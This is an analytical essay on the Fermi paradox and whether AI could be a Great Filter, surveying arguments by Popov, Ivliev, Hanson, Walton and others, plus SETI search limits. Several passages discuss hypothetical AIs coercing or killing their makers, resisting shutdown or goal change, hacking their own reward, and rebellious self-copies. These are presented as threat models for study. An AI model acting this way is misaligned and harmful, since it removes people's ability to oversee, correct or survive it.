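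*We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, an essay on LessWrong, identifies a premise of this case, that natural selection won't apply to AI. The premise is doubtful if machines copy themselves. Natural selection needs only things that make copies of themselves, with inherited differences that affect how many copies there are. Suppose that only one of a million machine civilisations sends out copies of itself, one every 10,000 years, and each copy does the same. After 20 rounds, or 200,000 years, it and its descendants number more than a million and outnumber all the others, even if none of them is aggressive.

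Rees and Livio could be right about a single machine that never makes independent copies, because it would have no competitors at home and no descendants that differ from it. But they would need to explain why nearly every civilisation ends up with such a machine.

### Popov's rational AI

In a May 2026 article in *Troitsky Variant*, a Russian science newspaper, the astrophysicist Sergei Popov proposed a more specific reason why machines would not spread through the Galaxy. As Ivliev summarises the argument, a civilisation's decisions eventually become too complex for its biological leaders, who hand more and more of them to AI. The AI decides more rationally, and it rejects filling the Galaxy if the main reasons for doing so are prestige and romance.

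The civilisation may do very well in this account, which doesn't require anyone to die or lose a war with the machines. According to Ivliev, the physicist Rudolf Albrecht made a related suggestion in the 1980s. He thought the technology needed to expand into space might change why people wanted to expand, and that humans might become passengers in systems they had created.

Popov's argument has an advantage over explanations that rely on alien culture, because its cause could apply across civilisations. Any civilisation that becomes complex enough might need AI to run it. But Ivliev replies, in line with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that rationality doesn't determine an AI's goals. An AI whose makers wanted a galactic empire might plan one more efficiently than they could. Popov's argument therefore also requires that AI discard its makers' desire for prestige, or that this desire fade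 for some other reason.

### Turning inward or waiting

Machines might also find better uses for their resources than travel. John Smart's 2012 transcension hypothesis is that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computation, and eventually leave the visible universe.

Signal delay is a good physical reason for a machine to stay compact. A signal takes about 16 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit and more than four years to reach the nearest star, so parts of a fast-thinking machine around different stars could hardly work together as one mind. However, the delay doesn't rule out sending separate minds to other stars. Smart's claim that civilisations *invariably* leave is much stronger than the physics supports.

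Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2017 that civilisations might be asleep. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals lie dormant through a hot season. It starts from the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings into which the computer releases its heat. The background temperature of space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In the extremely distant future it should fall to around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, so each joule could pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. An AI that wanted to compute as much as possible would then have a reason to save its energy and wait.

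Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel disputed the physics in 2019. They argued that a computer doesn't have to discard its disorder into the background of space. The universe still contains many systems far from maximum disorder, and a computer can use these to erase bits as well today as later. If they are right, waiting has no special benefit.

Even if waiting helps, an AI that wanted the most computation in the long run should spread out and store as much matter as it could before going to sleep. Stars keep burning while it sleeps, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Aestivation might explain why such a civilisation is inactive now, but not why it left so many stars shining.

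### Slow growth

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that civilisations can't keep growing exponentially, because their use of resources eventually exceeds the supply. Those that try must slow down or collapse. They cite Easter Island as a likely case of collapse, and the !Kung San of the Kalahari as an intelligent people who did not expand exponentially. If they are right, our failure to observe other civilisations rules out only those that expand exponentially. Slower ones could still exist, along with the remains of fast ones.

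Their premise is correct in the long run. If humanity's energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's whole output after about 3,100 years, and the output of a hundred billion Suns after about 5,600. But light takes 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so no civilisation could reach new stars fast enough to sustain that growth.

However, Hart's argument doesn't need exponential growth. In his example the frontier moves outward at a constant speed, and the civilisation behind it could have stopped growing long ago. A frontier that took 5 billion years to cross 100,000 light-years would average only 6 kilometres a second, about a third of the speed of Voyager 1. "Slower growth" therefore has to mean hardly any spread, or a collapse that stops it.

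Slow growth also limits the spread of machines less than the spread of settlers. Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves think that a slow-growing civilisation could explore with small, long-lived probes, and that probes 1 to 10 metres across might already be in the solar system, unnoticed. They think searching for such probes may be the best way to look for technological civilisations. Sustainability can more easily explain why nobody has colonised the solar system than why nobody has ever sent a probe.

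### An AI that enforces restraint

All of these explanations face the problem that a single faction within a civilisation could launch a probe. A contribution to an online discussion of AI in 2026 tried to solve this by arguing that powerful AI keeps civilisations small by force. If AI did not dominate its makers, it argues, a quiet sky would need separate explanations for the machines' restraint and the makers'. Human history gives little reason to expect every group in a biological species to show restraint for millions of years. A dominant AI, by contrast, could have stable preferences and impose them on everybody.

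The argument considers three ways in which an AI could keep its makers' footprint small:

- It could persuade them, but it would have to convince everyone and keep each new generation convinced.
- It could kill them, but it would then also have to choose to stay small itself.
- It could coerce them, which would work whether it thought expansion was dangerous, immoral or destabilising.

Coercion is the most likely explanation under this argument. If so, the filter would stop conspicuous expansion without necessarily causing extinction, and the AI's makers might live on comfortably under a government they couldn't overthrow.

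This explains how a whole civilisation could hold to one policy, but not why that policy would be restraint. An AI strong enough to forbid expansion could also organise it, without the quarrels that might have slowed its makers. The AI might want to hide from dangerous neighbours, or its technology might need little energy, but neither seems certain enough to apply everywhere. The argument also depends on humanity being unlikely to be the first civilisation able to spread. If civilisations are as rare as many biologists think, we may well be the first in our region, and enforced restraint isn't needed to explain why we see no others.

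### One exception is enough

Any explanation based on motive risks what Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues call the "monocultural fallacy", the assumption that all civilisations behave alike. A single civilisation that chose to spread would refute the explanation. Ivliev makes this objection to Popov, arguing that civilisations need not share values.

The size of the problem depends on how many civilisations there have been. Let q be the chance that a given civilisation ever starts an expansion that would reach us. If n civilisations decide independently, the chance that none of them does so is

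(1 − q)ⁿ

With 10 civilisations, there is an even chance that none expands if q, the chance that any one of them does, is about 7 per cent, so a fairly common preference for staying at home would be enough. For the same even chance, q has to be about 1 in 14,000 with Hart's 10,000 civilisations, and about 1 in 14 million with the 10 million living civilisations that Garrett's window allows. Lack of motive can plausibly explain why a handful of machine civilisations have stayed out of sight, but it is a much less plausible explanation for millions.

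The formula assumes that civilisations make their decisions independently. Defenders of the motive explanations should object to this assumption, because a common cause could affect all civilisations at once. If Popov has found a reason that every advanced AI would recognise, it makes no difference how many there are.

A single civilisation could also impose restraint on the others. Haqq-Misra and Baum mention the zoo hypothesis, in which extraterrestrials have set Earth aside as a wildlife reserve and watch it in secret. One old AI might enforce such a rule throughout the Galaxy. This would avoid the monocultural fallacy, but it would require one civilisation to have already spread almost everywhere and to stop every newcomer without leaving any sign that we could recognise.

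Ivliev thinks a simpler explanation is that no old civilisation capable of such expansion ever arose close enough to reach us, which would not require perfect restraint or secrecy. But he also expects any expansion to be quiet, with small probes that would be hard to find, and says that searches for them remain underdeveloped. If so, the lack of known probes supports his conclusion less than he suggests.

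### Ivliev's case for backups

Ivliev gives six reasons why a rational AI would send something to other stars: to survive a local disaster, preserve knowledge, study other planets, preserve biological life, keep spare computing capacity, and create options for the future. None of them depends on prestige. He puts the case for backups as a simple condition:

pV > c

Here p is the chance, over a billion years, of a disaster that would end a civilisation with no backup elsewhere, and V is the value the civilisation places on its survival and heritage. Ivliev defines c as the share of the civilisation's energy budget that the backup programme would use, so c has to be converted into the same units as V before the two can be compared. Since a small probe would use almost none of an advanced civilisation's energy, he concludes that even a small p is enough to justify the programme.

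The condition holds up well if the AI is impatient. Suppose disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of striking each year, and the AI values each future year 0.1 per cent less than the year before. Complete protection is then worth only about a millionth of V to the AI today, though that might still exceed the cost of a few small probes.

But the condition leaves out two things that could matter more than the cost. The backup might fail, and it might become a rival. Let s be the chance that it works when the civilisation needs it, r the chance over the same period that it turns against its makers, and D the damage if it does. The condition becomes

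p × s × V > c + r × D

If a hostile backup could destroy everything its makers value, D equals V. When c is negligible, the condition reduces to

p × s > r

An AI may then have reason not to send a probe, even if one takes few resources to build. If p is 1 per cent and s is 10 per cent, the AI should send a backup only if the chance of creating a deadly rival is below 1 in 1,000.

Sending more backups raises both the chance that one works and the chance that one rebels, though in different ways. In the table, p stays at 1 per cent and s at 10 per cent for each backup, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a deadly rival. These numbers are illustrative, and the backups are assumed to succeed or fail independently.

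| Backups | Chance that at least one works | Reduction in the risk of ruin | Chance of at least one deadly rival | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10% | 0.001% | +0.10% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.65% | 0.01% | +0.64% |
| 44 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.04% | +0.95% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% | about 0 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1.0% | 9.5% | −8.5% |

The best number of backups is about 44. Beyond that, another backup adds almost no safety, because one of the others will very probably work, but it still adds the same small risk of rebellion. Under these assumptions, Ivliev's programme of one probe for each of the 10,000 stars within 100 light-years would be a serious mistake. It would be reasonable if the risk of rebellion were a thousand times smaller, but nobody knows how to estimate that risk.

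A less capable backup might be safer. An archive that can't act will never become a rival, but it can't rebuild a civilisation either, and somebody would have to find it. A backup that can restart industry around another star, make decisions without instructions and defend itself is much more useful, but it also has most of what it would need to compete with its makers.

### What Popov could answer

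Popov could therefore accept Ivliev's case for backups and still expect a quiet Galaxy. The condition pV > c may justify the first few copies. If three independent copies each have a 1 per cent chance of destruction over some period, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. A civilisation that only wanted security could stop there, within a few light-years of home. Reaching us from far away would usually require copies that kept making more copies long after the original civilisation was safe.

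It could also spread its machines through the outer reaches of its own system, which would protect them from many disasters, with communication delays of months or a year instead of decades. Ivliev is right that a single star is a single point of failure, but a civilisation around a star like the Sun would have billions of years of warning before the star grew old, and it could move away without a growing population of copies.

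Fear of rivals would also give a rational AI reason for caution. It might trust its own goals completely and still doubt that a copy 50 light-years away would keep them for a million years. Any agent that cares what its copies do faces this problem, whatever its other goals are. Popov's explanation needs a cause that different AIs share, and this fear comes closer to one than his remarks about prestige do.

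Scientific curiosity is harder for Popov to deal with. A backup can go to any safe place, whereas a scientist might want to visit this particular planet, which has had life for billions of years. A simple instrument that can't copy itself would also be much less likely to become a rival. Popov could reply that large telescopes might be good enough, or that a few silent instruments could be here without our knowing. Ivliev himself expects ethical civilisations to watch living worlds from airless bodies rather than land on them. With the second reply, Popov could keep his claim about empires, but he would have to concede that machines travel between stars.

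Popov does not adequately explain why an AI with an unlimited goal, such as doing as much computation as possible or making as many copies of its makers as it can, would not spread. Security is only a means for such an AI, and each new star would help it achieve more of its goal. It might judge that gain to be worth the danger from its own copies. His explanation works only if such goals are extremely rare, or if the danger from copies is great enough to stop even the AIs that have them.

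## Would an AI that destroyed its makers spread into space itself?

An AI with an unlimited goal has the same reason to use other stars whether its makers are alive or dead. This is a problem for the idea that AI is the Great Filter, because an AI that kills its makers and then fills the Galaxy has still completed the last step on Hanson's path, a colonisation explosion.

### The objection to an AI filter

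The objection has four premises:

1. An AI able to defeat a whole civilisation is highly capable.
2. More matter and energy would help it achieve almost any goal.
3. It would therefore expand beyond its planet, and later beyond its star.
4. We would see the expansion, or it would already have reached us.

If all four are true, replacement can't explain the Great Silence.

Hanson made most of this argument in 1998. He even considered probes built to hunt down other life. He thought they would settle the systems they visited if settling took few resources, because this would give them more probes and leave less for competitors. Later, in a blog post about disasters that might stop humanity from using the resources of space, he added in brackets that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". An unfriendly AI is one whose goals conflict with human welfare.

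In *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis (2012) developed that remark into an argument. If AI regularly destroyed civilisations like ours, he wrote, we should see their AIs spreading across the universe, or one of them should have wiped us out. He accepted that AI might still be very dangerous. Intelligent life might arise on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰, for instance, and then have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving AI. AI would then destroy nine civilisations out of ten, but the rarity of intelligent life would account for nearly all of the filter.

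Many of Lewis's readers already agreed. One wrote that researchers at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI, had always thought AI made the filter harder to explain. Another asked who had ever argued the opposite, and the person who answered couldn't name anyone. That opposite view did appear in lists of possible solutions to the Fermi paradox, though, and Bailey and Garrett have since defended it at length.

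*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* makes the same objection, that an AI filter would require the AI to stop growing somewhere between today's level and the level at which we could see it. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014) states its conclusion in its title. One reader thought the argument was valid but the conclusion too strong. The reader pointed out that any filter requires something surprising to happen, so we should take even unlikely possibilities seriously, such as a basic mistake in our astrophysics. This is a fair reason not to treat easy expansion as certain.

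### Why most goals call for more resources

The second premise rests on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The intermediate goals he lists include survival, self-improvement, resources, better technology and keeping the same final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would show the same "basic AI drives" unless their designers took care to prevent it.

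The reasoning starts with a machine that chooses whatever makes it more likely to achieve its goal, or to achieve it more completely. It can't succeed if someone switches it off, and it will pursue something else if someone changes its goal, so it has reason to prevent both. It can also use matter and energy to make computers, tools, defences or spare parts. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems can always use more computers, and one whose goal is to preserve a single painting for ever can use more guards and sources of power.

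Most of the energy an AI could use is in space. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of roughly a hundred billion stars in the Galaxy. An AI could therefore multiply its energy supply about two billion times by leaving its planet, and up to another hundred billion times by leaving its star.

Hanson expected expansion for a different reason. In a competitive society some members will want to leave even if most don't, and a few are enough. He limited this claim to societies that let many of their members act on different views. An AI that had taken sole control of a planet might not allow that, in which case Hanson's reason would not apply. Instrumental convergence would still be a reason to expect expansion, because it applies even to a single machine with no rivals.

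Spreading into space would require a machine that pursues goals. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) begins her outline of the argument for AI danger with the premise that AI will be goal-directed, then lists the holes she sees in the argument. The usual reasons to expect goal-directed AI are that it would be valuable, that training might produce it by accident, and that a system with a weak tendency to pursue goals might develop a stronger one. These reasons make such machines likely but not certain, and a system with no lasting goals could still do enormous harm by mistake or through misuse.

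The objection can tolerate many exceptions, however, while an AI filter can tolerate very few. Garrett's birth rate of one civilisation a century gives 50 million civilisations in five billion years. Suppose AI kills the makers in nearly all of them, but only one lethal AI in a thousand outlives its makers, and only one in a thousand of those expands. That still leaves

50,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 50

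expanding AIs, and one would be enough to reach us.

### When the machines die too

The objection that such an AI would spread into space doesn't apply if the AI dies out along with its makers. The nuclear war Garrett describes would destroy the power stations and factories that the machines depend on, and the AI that started it wouldn't need to be highly capable, so the objection's first premise fails.

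A war works as a filter only if it kills everyone or prevents recovery for good. A civilisation that needs 10,000 years to rebuild has lost almost no time on the scale of the Galaxy's history. Suppose it has a chance g of getting through the dangerous stage each time it reaches it, that failure means war, and that a fraction f of wars are final. After any other war it rebuilds and tries again. The chance that it eventually gets through is

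g / (g + f − g × f)

If g is 1 per cent and one war in ten is final, this comes to about 9 per cent. Even if every war is final, 1 per cent of civilisations, or 500,000 of the 50 million, get through. For such wars to be the filter, nearly every civilisation would have to fight one, and hardly any could recover. AI would also be only one of several possible triggers, so it would be more accurate to call nuclear weapons the filter.

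An AI might also be able to kill its makers but not maintain itself. Killing requires much less than running an industry. An AI might design a lethal germ on somebody else's computers, then stop when the electricity failed. To carry on, it would need what Ellery calls closure, meaning machines that could mine, refine, make chips and repair one another without help.

A commenter on Walton's essay *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* dismisses this gap between an AI's ability to kill and its ability to survive. The commenter argues that a machine that could wipe out humanity with tiny robots in a second could surely reach the Moon, and that an AI that couldn't colonise space would be nothing to fear. This is plausible for an AI that wins through better technology in every field, but an AI could also design a deadly germ while being incompetent at everything else.

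AI and its makers could die out together in the period after AI becomes able to kill everyone and before machines can run without people. If that period lasts 20 years, AI would have to destroy half of the remaining civilisations every year to leave only one in a million. An AI that planned ahead would have good reason to wait, since it couldn't keep running without its engineers. The killing would therefore have to come from systems that don't plan that far ahead, or from people who use AI as a weapon.

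Walton thinks the risk of losing both makers and machines is highest just before a civilisation leaves its planet. Earlier, information travelled slowly and weapons were weaker. Later, the distances between settlements will slow both weapons and information. If he is right, joint extinction could stop each civilisation only during a short period.

### Goals that are local or soon met

An AI that killed its makers might then have nothing left to do. An AI told to make a trillion paperclips might destroy a civilisation for the metal and stop once it had made them. One of Lewis's readers proposed the example of an AI told to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It could satisfy this instruction by putting everyone into permanent artificial bliss, blowing up the Sun and shutting down.

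Another reader replied that such an AI would still have reason to check its work, because the device for blowing up the Sun might have failed, or aliens might restore the Sun afterwards. An AI that cared only about its chance of success, and could send probes with few resources, would send them to make sure. The paperclip maker would also have reason to check, because it might have miscounted. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but these machines would have no reason to forgo even a tiny gain. They would stop only if their makers had told them that 99.99 per cent certainty was enough, or had made them count resource use as a drawback.

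An AI that learned to give itself its own reward might still spread into space, as Slate Star Codex describes. If the reward is a number, the AI sets it as high as its memory allows, and then needs more memory to hold a higher number. It could take over all the world's computers and turn other things, including human civilisation, into computers. It could also turn the rest of the solar system into memory.

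Another reader of Lewis's post suggested that an AI that doesn't consume stars was probably meant to be safe, because its makers would have had to deliberately penalise gathering resources. If so, a filter of this kind requires nearly every civilisation to keep its AI at home and still be destroyed by it. This could happen sometimes, since "stay on this planet" may be easier to specify than "don't harm us". But nearly all the builders who got the second instruction fatally wrong would have to specify and check the first one correctly.

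### Machines that stop when their makers die out

Dougan expects machines to remain tools and to stop working once their makers have died out from having too few children. His reasoning would be circular if he used it to explain why we see no machines colonising the universe, because that absence is his reason for thinking that machines elsewhere remained tools. He would need some other reason to think that machines always remain tools.

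His population forecasts also weaken his argument. If women everywhere had 0.6 children on average, which he gives as the current figure for Korea, there would be 10 million people left in 2273 and one in 2647. If they had 1.35, those dates would be 2549 and 3607. While the population fell from 10 million to one, machines would have to keep a technological society going for more than 370 years in the first case and more than 1,000 in the second. By the end they would be maintaining themselves almost without help. Ivliev estimates, perhaps unreliably, that humanity could launch interstellar probes in 50 to 200 years, long before the last people die in either of Dougan's forecasts.

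Machines could also reach other stars while remaining tools. Tipler's probe needs instructions but no wish to travel, so one order from a living person could start it, and it would continue after its makers were extinct. Dougan's explanation works only if, in nearly every civilisation, nobody gives that order during centuries of decline. It also requires the machines to be built to stop when they have no living users, and he doesn't say why engineers everywhere would build them that way.

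### An AI that destroys itself later

A machine civilisation could also fail after replacing its makers. Rival AIs might go to war with each other. One of Walton's readers suggested that civilisations might first build something like our language models, able to copy their makers' skills well enough to kill them, but still liable to make things up in unfamiliar situations. Such an AI might make a fatal mistake before it spread. The reader called this pure speculation, and there is no evidence that alien AI would start out this way.

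Self-destruction could keep an AI from spreading into space only if it happened fairly soon. Hanson pointed out that once a civilisation has spread beyond the reach of any single disaster, only another advanced civilisation should be able to stop it, because surviving colonies can resettle any that die. An AI that takes over a planet may need only decades or centuries to spread that far, and a cautious one could send out a few backups as soon as it could. Self-destruction can therefore explain an absence of spreading AIs only if nearly every AI fails within a few centuries of destroying its makers, even though many would see the danger coming.

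One of Lewis's readers suggested that every technological civilisation eventually carries out an experiment that unexpectedly wrecks its planet. Since physics is the same around every star, this could happen everywhere without all civilisations sharing a culture or all AIs sharing a goal. A superintelligence might reach the experiment sooner because it would do research faster, but it would only bring forward a disaster its makers would have caused anyway. The explanation also requires the experiment to happen before anyone has settled far enough away to survive it.

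The same reader also suggested that an industry able to maintain itself might be too large to fit into a starship. Civilisations, including machine ones, would then spread only as far as they could send spare parts. An AI could still survive at home indefinitely and be capable in every other way. If this limit is real, it would stop friendly and unfriendly AIs alike, and the filter would be an engineering problem. Ellery's proposed 10-tonne factory suggests that the limit isn't real, but nobody has built one.

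### Whether we would notice the expansion

Hanson expected colonists to change the places they settled in visible ways. They might turn a star's asteroids into solar collectors, or drop a little nuclear waste into the star, which would change its spectrum. He accepted that small colonies in our own asteroid belt could be hard to detect. (What astronomers have searched for, and ruled out, comes in the next section.)

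Very fast expansion might be hard to see coming. If machines start from the far side of the Galaxy, 100,000 light-years away, and travel at speed v, light from their starting point gets here before them by

100,000 × (c/v − 1) years

where c is the speed of light. We can also ask how many expansions would be visible but still on their way. If they start at random in space and time, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, the share that hasn't arrived is 1 − (v/c)³ of all those whose light has had time to reach us.

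| Speed of expansion | Warning from 100,000 light-years away | Share still on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 900,000 years | 99.9% |
| 50% | 100,000 years | 88% |
| 90% | 11,000 years | 27% |
| 99% | 1,000 years | 3% |
| 99.9% | 100 years | 0.3% |

If they spread at a tenth of light speed, we should see nearly all of them long before they arrive, but at 99.9 per cent we would probably see nothing until just before they reached us. *Once we can see them, it's too late*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about a later model of Hanson's, takes its title from this idea.

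One of Lewis's readers thought this resolved the Fermi paradox, because young civilisations can exist only where the machines haven't arrived, and they would nearly always see an empty sky. But at 99.9 per cent of light speed, 997 of every 1,000 expansions whose light could have reached us would already be here. Another reader replied that if such expansions were common, most civilisations would arise early, before the machines had taken the available planets. Near-light speed explains why we don't see an expansion approaching, but it leaves open why none has arrived. (How our own existence affects the evidence is a separate question, which comes later.)

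Such speeds would also be very hard to maintain. The reader proposed sending a tiny seed at 99.9 per cent of light speed, followed by instructions on a laser beam. Each kilogram of seed would need about 400,000 times as much energy as a kilogram of Ivliev's probe, and the reader didn't know how to slow the seed down. If the machines travelled in hops of 10 light-years and spent one year at each stop building the next seed, their average speed would fall to 91 per cent of light speed. They could avoid the stops only by launching seeds directly at distant stars.

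An expanding AI might also hide. Another of Lewis's readers described a game in which 100 players sit in separate rooms, and nobody knows which of them is the strongest. Each chooses to expand or hide. If the strongest player expands, it gets a large prize and the others get nothing. If it hides, every player who hid gets a small prize, and those who expanded get nothing.

Suppose everyone else hides. A player who hides too gets a. A player who expands has a 1 in 100 chance of being the strongest and winning A, so hiding is better only if

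A / 100 < a

If everyone else expands, expanding is always better, because a player who hides has only a 1 in 100 chance of getting even the small prize. Hiding can be stable if the large prize is worth less than 100 times the small one. An AI that mainly wants to survive might value a whole galaxy only a little more than one safe star. But an AI that wants as much energy as possible would value the galaxy about a hundred billion times as much as the star, and would take the gamble. Instrumental convergence makes these energy-seeking AIs the most dangerous to their makers, so hiding is a poor explanation for their absence.

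Universe Today points out that a few small probes like Ivliev's might escape our notice without hiding, even in our own solar system. This is a serious weakness in the fourth premise, but it doesn't support the idea that AI is a Great Filter. If a lethal AI has spread quietly, it has survived and crossed between stars, and we still have to explain why it stays inconspicuous.

### Killing the makers and then staying at home

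Walton, an Earth scientist, wrote his essay in reply to Rees and Livio's suggestion in Scientific American that machines might not expand. He thinks it would be very odd for an AI to be aggressive enough to kill its makers yet have no interest in expanding, and almost every lethal AI would need to combine these traits. He concludes that either AI destroys itself along with its makers, or humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to come this far. He prefers the second explanation, which he calls "Rare AI", partly because of growing evidence that the Earth is unusual.

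Walton's argument is strongest if the AI kills for resources or security. An AI that destroys a civilisation to build computers would still have uses for matter beyond its home planet. The machine that Slate Star Codex describes kills its makers without hostility, only because it can use the matter they are made of, and it would still be very likely to colonise space.

But an AI that killed its makers incidentally wouldn't always expand into space. It might poison the air while running a factory for a local purpose, or kill them through a mistake in a medical programme. It might also kill them to stop them switching it off, then detect no further threat. In these cases, killing isn't evidence of the general appetite that Walton infers from it.

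His essay also contains a better reason why a lethal AI might stay at home. He argues that copies of an AI spread through the Galaxy could not stay identical, because signals between them take so long and each copy has to adapt to local materials. An AI determined not to evolve would therefore have to avoid expanding. Walton uses this to show that expanding machines would be subject to natural selection. But it also suggests how an AI that cared above all about keeping its goals unchanged could end up with the combination he finds so odd. It might kill its makers because they could alter those goals, and stay at home because its copies would gradually abandon them.

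This makes the combination possible, but a filter requires it to be nearly universal. More resources will serve some AIs' goals so well that a little drift in distant copies is worth accepting. An AI could also collect energy and material by sending out machines too simple to change its goals or copy themselves. For the filter to hold, few of the 50 million civilisations could have built an AI of either sort.

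### The cost to Garrett's thesis

Bailey and Garrett both describe machines that would be good at surviving in space. Al-Sibai, in *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying "Great Filter"*, quotes Bailey's warning that signalling to an extraterrestrial AI "may not be in our best interest". The warning makes sense only if such an AI outlives its makers and can affect us from another star. Garrett goes further and says that post-biological civilisations would be especially well adapted to space.

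This remark leaves Garrett with two options. He could avoid the objection by dropping replacement and relying on AI-triggered war, but then superintelligence would play no part in the filter, and nearly every civilisation would have to destroy itself before building a superintelligence. Or he could keep replacement and add that the machines nearly always go silent and stay at home. He would need a separate explanation for that, which is harder to find because he praises the machines' fitness for space.

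His formula keeps the number of communicating civilisations near two only if machines that transmit for 10 million years survive no more than about 5 in every million disasters. Yet he also thinks a superintelligence could probably keep running without its makers.

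## What the searches have ruled out

Machines that outlived their makers might be transmitting, collecting starlight or sitting unnoticed in our own solar system. Astronomers have looked for signs of all three, but they have put far more effort into searching for transmissions than for machines in the solar system.

### Narrowband radio signals

Most radio searches look for signals only a few hertz wide, because no known natural source emits signals that narrow. The best-known recent search is Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million programme announced in 2015. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (Price, Enriquez and colleagues, 2019) reports observations of 1,327 stars within about 160 light-years. The Green Bank telescope in West Virginia covered 1,138 of them at 1.10 to 2.80 gigahertz, and the Parkes telescope in Australia covered 189 at 2.60 to 3.45 gigahertz.

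The main difficulty was interference from human transmitters. The telescope therefore pointed at a star for five minutes and away from it for five, three times over. A signal from the star should appear in all three observations of it and in none of the others. Its frequency should also drift, because the Earth turns and the transmitter probably moves too. Software found about 52 million signals, of which about 21,000 appeared only when the telescope was pointed at the star, and none of these remained a candidate after inspection.

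Astronomers state the limit as the power a transmitter would need if it radiated equally in all directions. A dish that concentrates its power in a beam needs far less. Arecibo's planetary radar in Puerto Rico transmitted about 1 megawatt, but within its beam the signal was as strong as one from a 10¹³-watt transmitter radiating in all directions. Price and colleagues put their limits at 2.1 × 10¹² watts for Green Bank and 9.1 × 10¹² watts for Parkes. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) gives a figure of about 10¹³ watts after a later correction. The survey could therefore have detected a radar like Arecibo's, but only if the radar was pointing at us at the time.

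Price and colleagues allowed for an even chance that interference hid a signal. They concluded that fewer than 0.45 per cent of stars have such a transmitter in Green Bank's lower band, and fewer than 0.37 per cent in its upper band. But 0.37 per cent of a hundred billion stars is 370 million, so the Galaxy could still hold hundreds of millions of these transmitters.

Later searches have covered more stars or reached fainter signals. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) compares several of them. One used two stations of LOFAR, a European network of low-frequency antennas, and found no continuous transmitter above roughly 10¹⁷ watts in about 400,000 star systems. It covered 300 times as many targets as the earlier search, but a transmitter would have to be 10,000 times as powerful to be detected.

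*A Deep SETI Search for Technosignatures in the TRAPPIST-1 System with FAST* (2025) used China's giant FAST dish to study one nearby star with seven rocky planets. The search would have detected a steady signal of 1.4 × 10¹⁰ watts, but it could have missed short pulses, broadband signals, transmitters that change frequency quickly, and beams that rarely sweep past us.

Breakthrough Listen now also analyses data from the MeerKAT array in South Africa while other astronomers use it. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) reports that this search has made about 1.2 million usable pointings since mid-2022 and adds roughly 29,000 previously unobserved stars a month. The paper also describes the programme's most famous false alarm, a drifting signal that seemed to reach the Parkes telescope from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The signal passed every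 filter then in use, and the team traced it to human technology only after finding similar signals when the telescope was pointing elsewhere.

### How much of the search is done

In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018), Wright, Kanodia and Lubar tried to measure how much radio searching remains. They treated possible signals as a space with eight dimensions: three for position, and one each for sensitivity, frequency, bandwidth, repetition rate and polarisation. A complete search would find every transmitter that looked at least as strong as Arecibo's radar, out to about 33,000 light-years and at frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz. It would include signals that repeat only once a year.

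The large radio searches up to 2018 had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this space. If the whole space were the Earth's oceans, the searches had covered about 8,000 litres, which is between a large hot tub and a small swimming pool. The astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues had earlier compared the search to a glass of water. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives the full range of their estimate as 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres, depending on whether a transmitter lasts 100 years or 3 billion.

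These comparisons help rebut the claim that astronomers have listened everywhere and heard nothing. Wright and colleagues point out that a Breakthrough Listen search of 692 stars couldn't rule out megawatt transmitters broadcasting continuously in all directions, even if they were spaced about one light-year apart.

The fraction of the search space covered depends on where its boundaries are set, and it counts empty space as much as space around a star, so it isn't the chance that we would have found somebody. For transmitters that are always on, a five-minute observation is as good as a year-long one, and the fraction covered by a five-minute search rises by a factor of about 100,000. The searches are therefore much stronger evidence against a permanent beacon near us than against an occasional signal from far away.

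### Broadband surveys and lasers

Zuckerman thinks ordinary astronomy may already have done much of the searching. A civilisation trying hard to reach us would send so much power that it wouldn't need to confine its signal to a few hertz. At 650 light-years, the 60-megawatt beam he imagines would produce a signal of 10¹⁰ janskys, the unit radio astronomers use for brightness, in a band a few hertz wide. Averaged over the 2-megahertz channels of the VLA Sky Survey, made for other purposes with an array in New Mexico, the signal would still reach about 10,000 janskys, ten times the brightness of the Crab Nebula, one of the brightest radio sources in the sky. The survey could detect a source of a thousandth of a jansky, but neither it nor similar surveys had reported detecting any old, Sun-like star.

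Zuckerman nevertheless considered a numerical radio limit premature, because these surveys cover only a few frequencies. Croft has since calculated a limit for 2 to 4 gigahertz, using the same survey and 210,191 stars within about 330 light-years. He first matched the stars with known radio sources. Of 51 close matches, 50 were natural emitters, and the remaining source was not at the star. He then measured the radio brightness at the position of nearly every star, including those with no catalogued source.

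Natural flares can look like transmitters in such data, so Croft treated small, active stars more cautiously. Among about 33,000 apparently single stars that are Sun-like or hotter, fewer than 1 in 6,700 has a steady transmitter above 10⁹ watts per hertz. Such a transmitter would need 2 × 10¹⁸ watts to fill the whole band in all directions. Zuckerman's 60-megawatt beam would look about 100,000 times stronger than that to us, because it would direct nearly all its power at the Earth's orbit.

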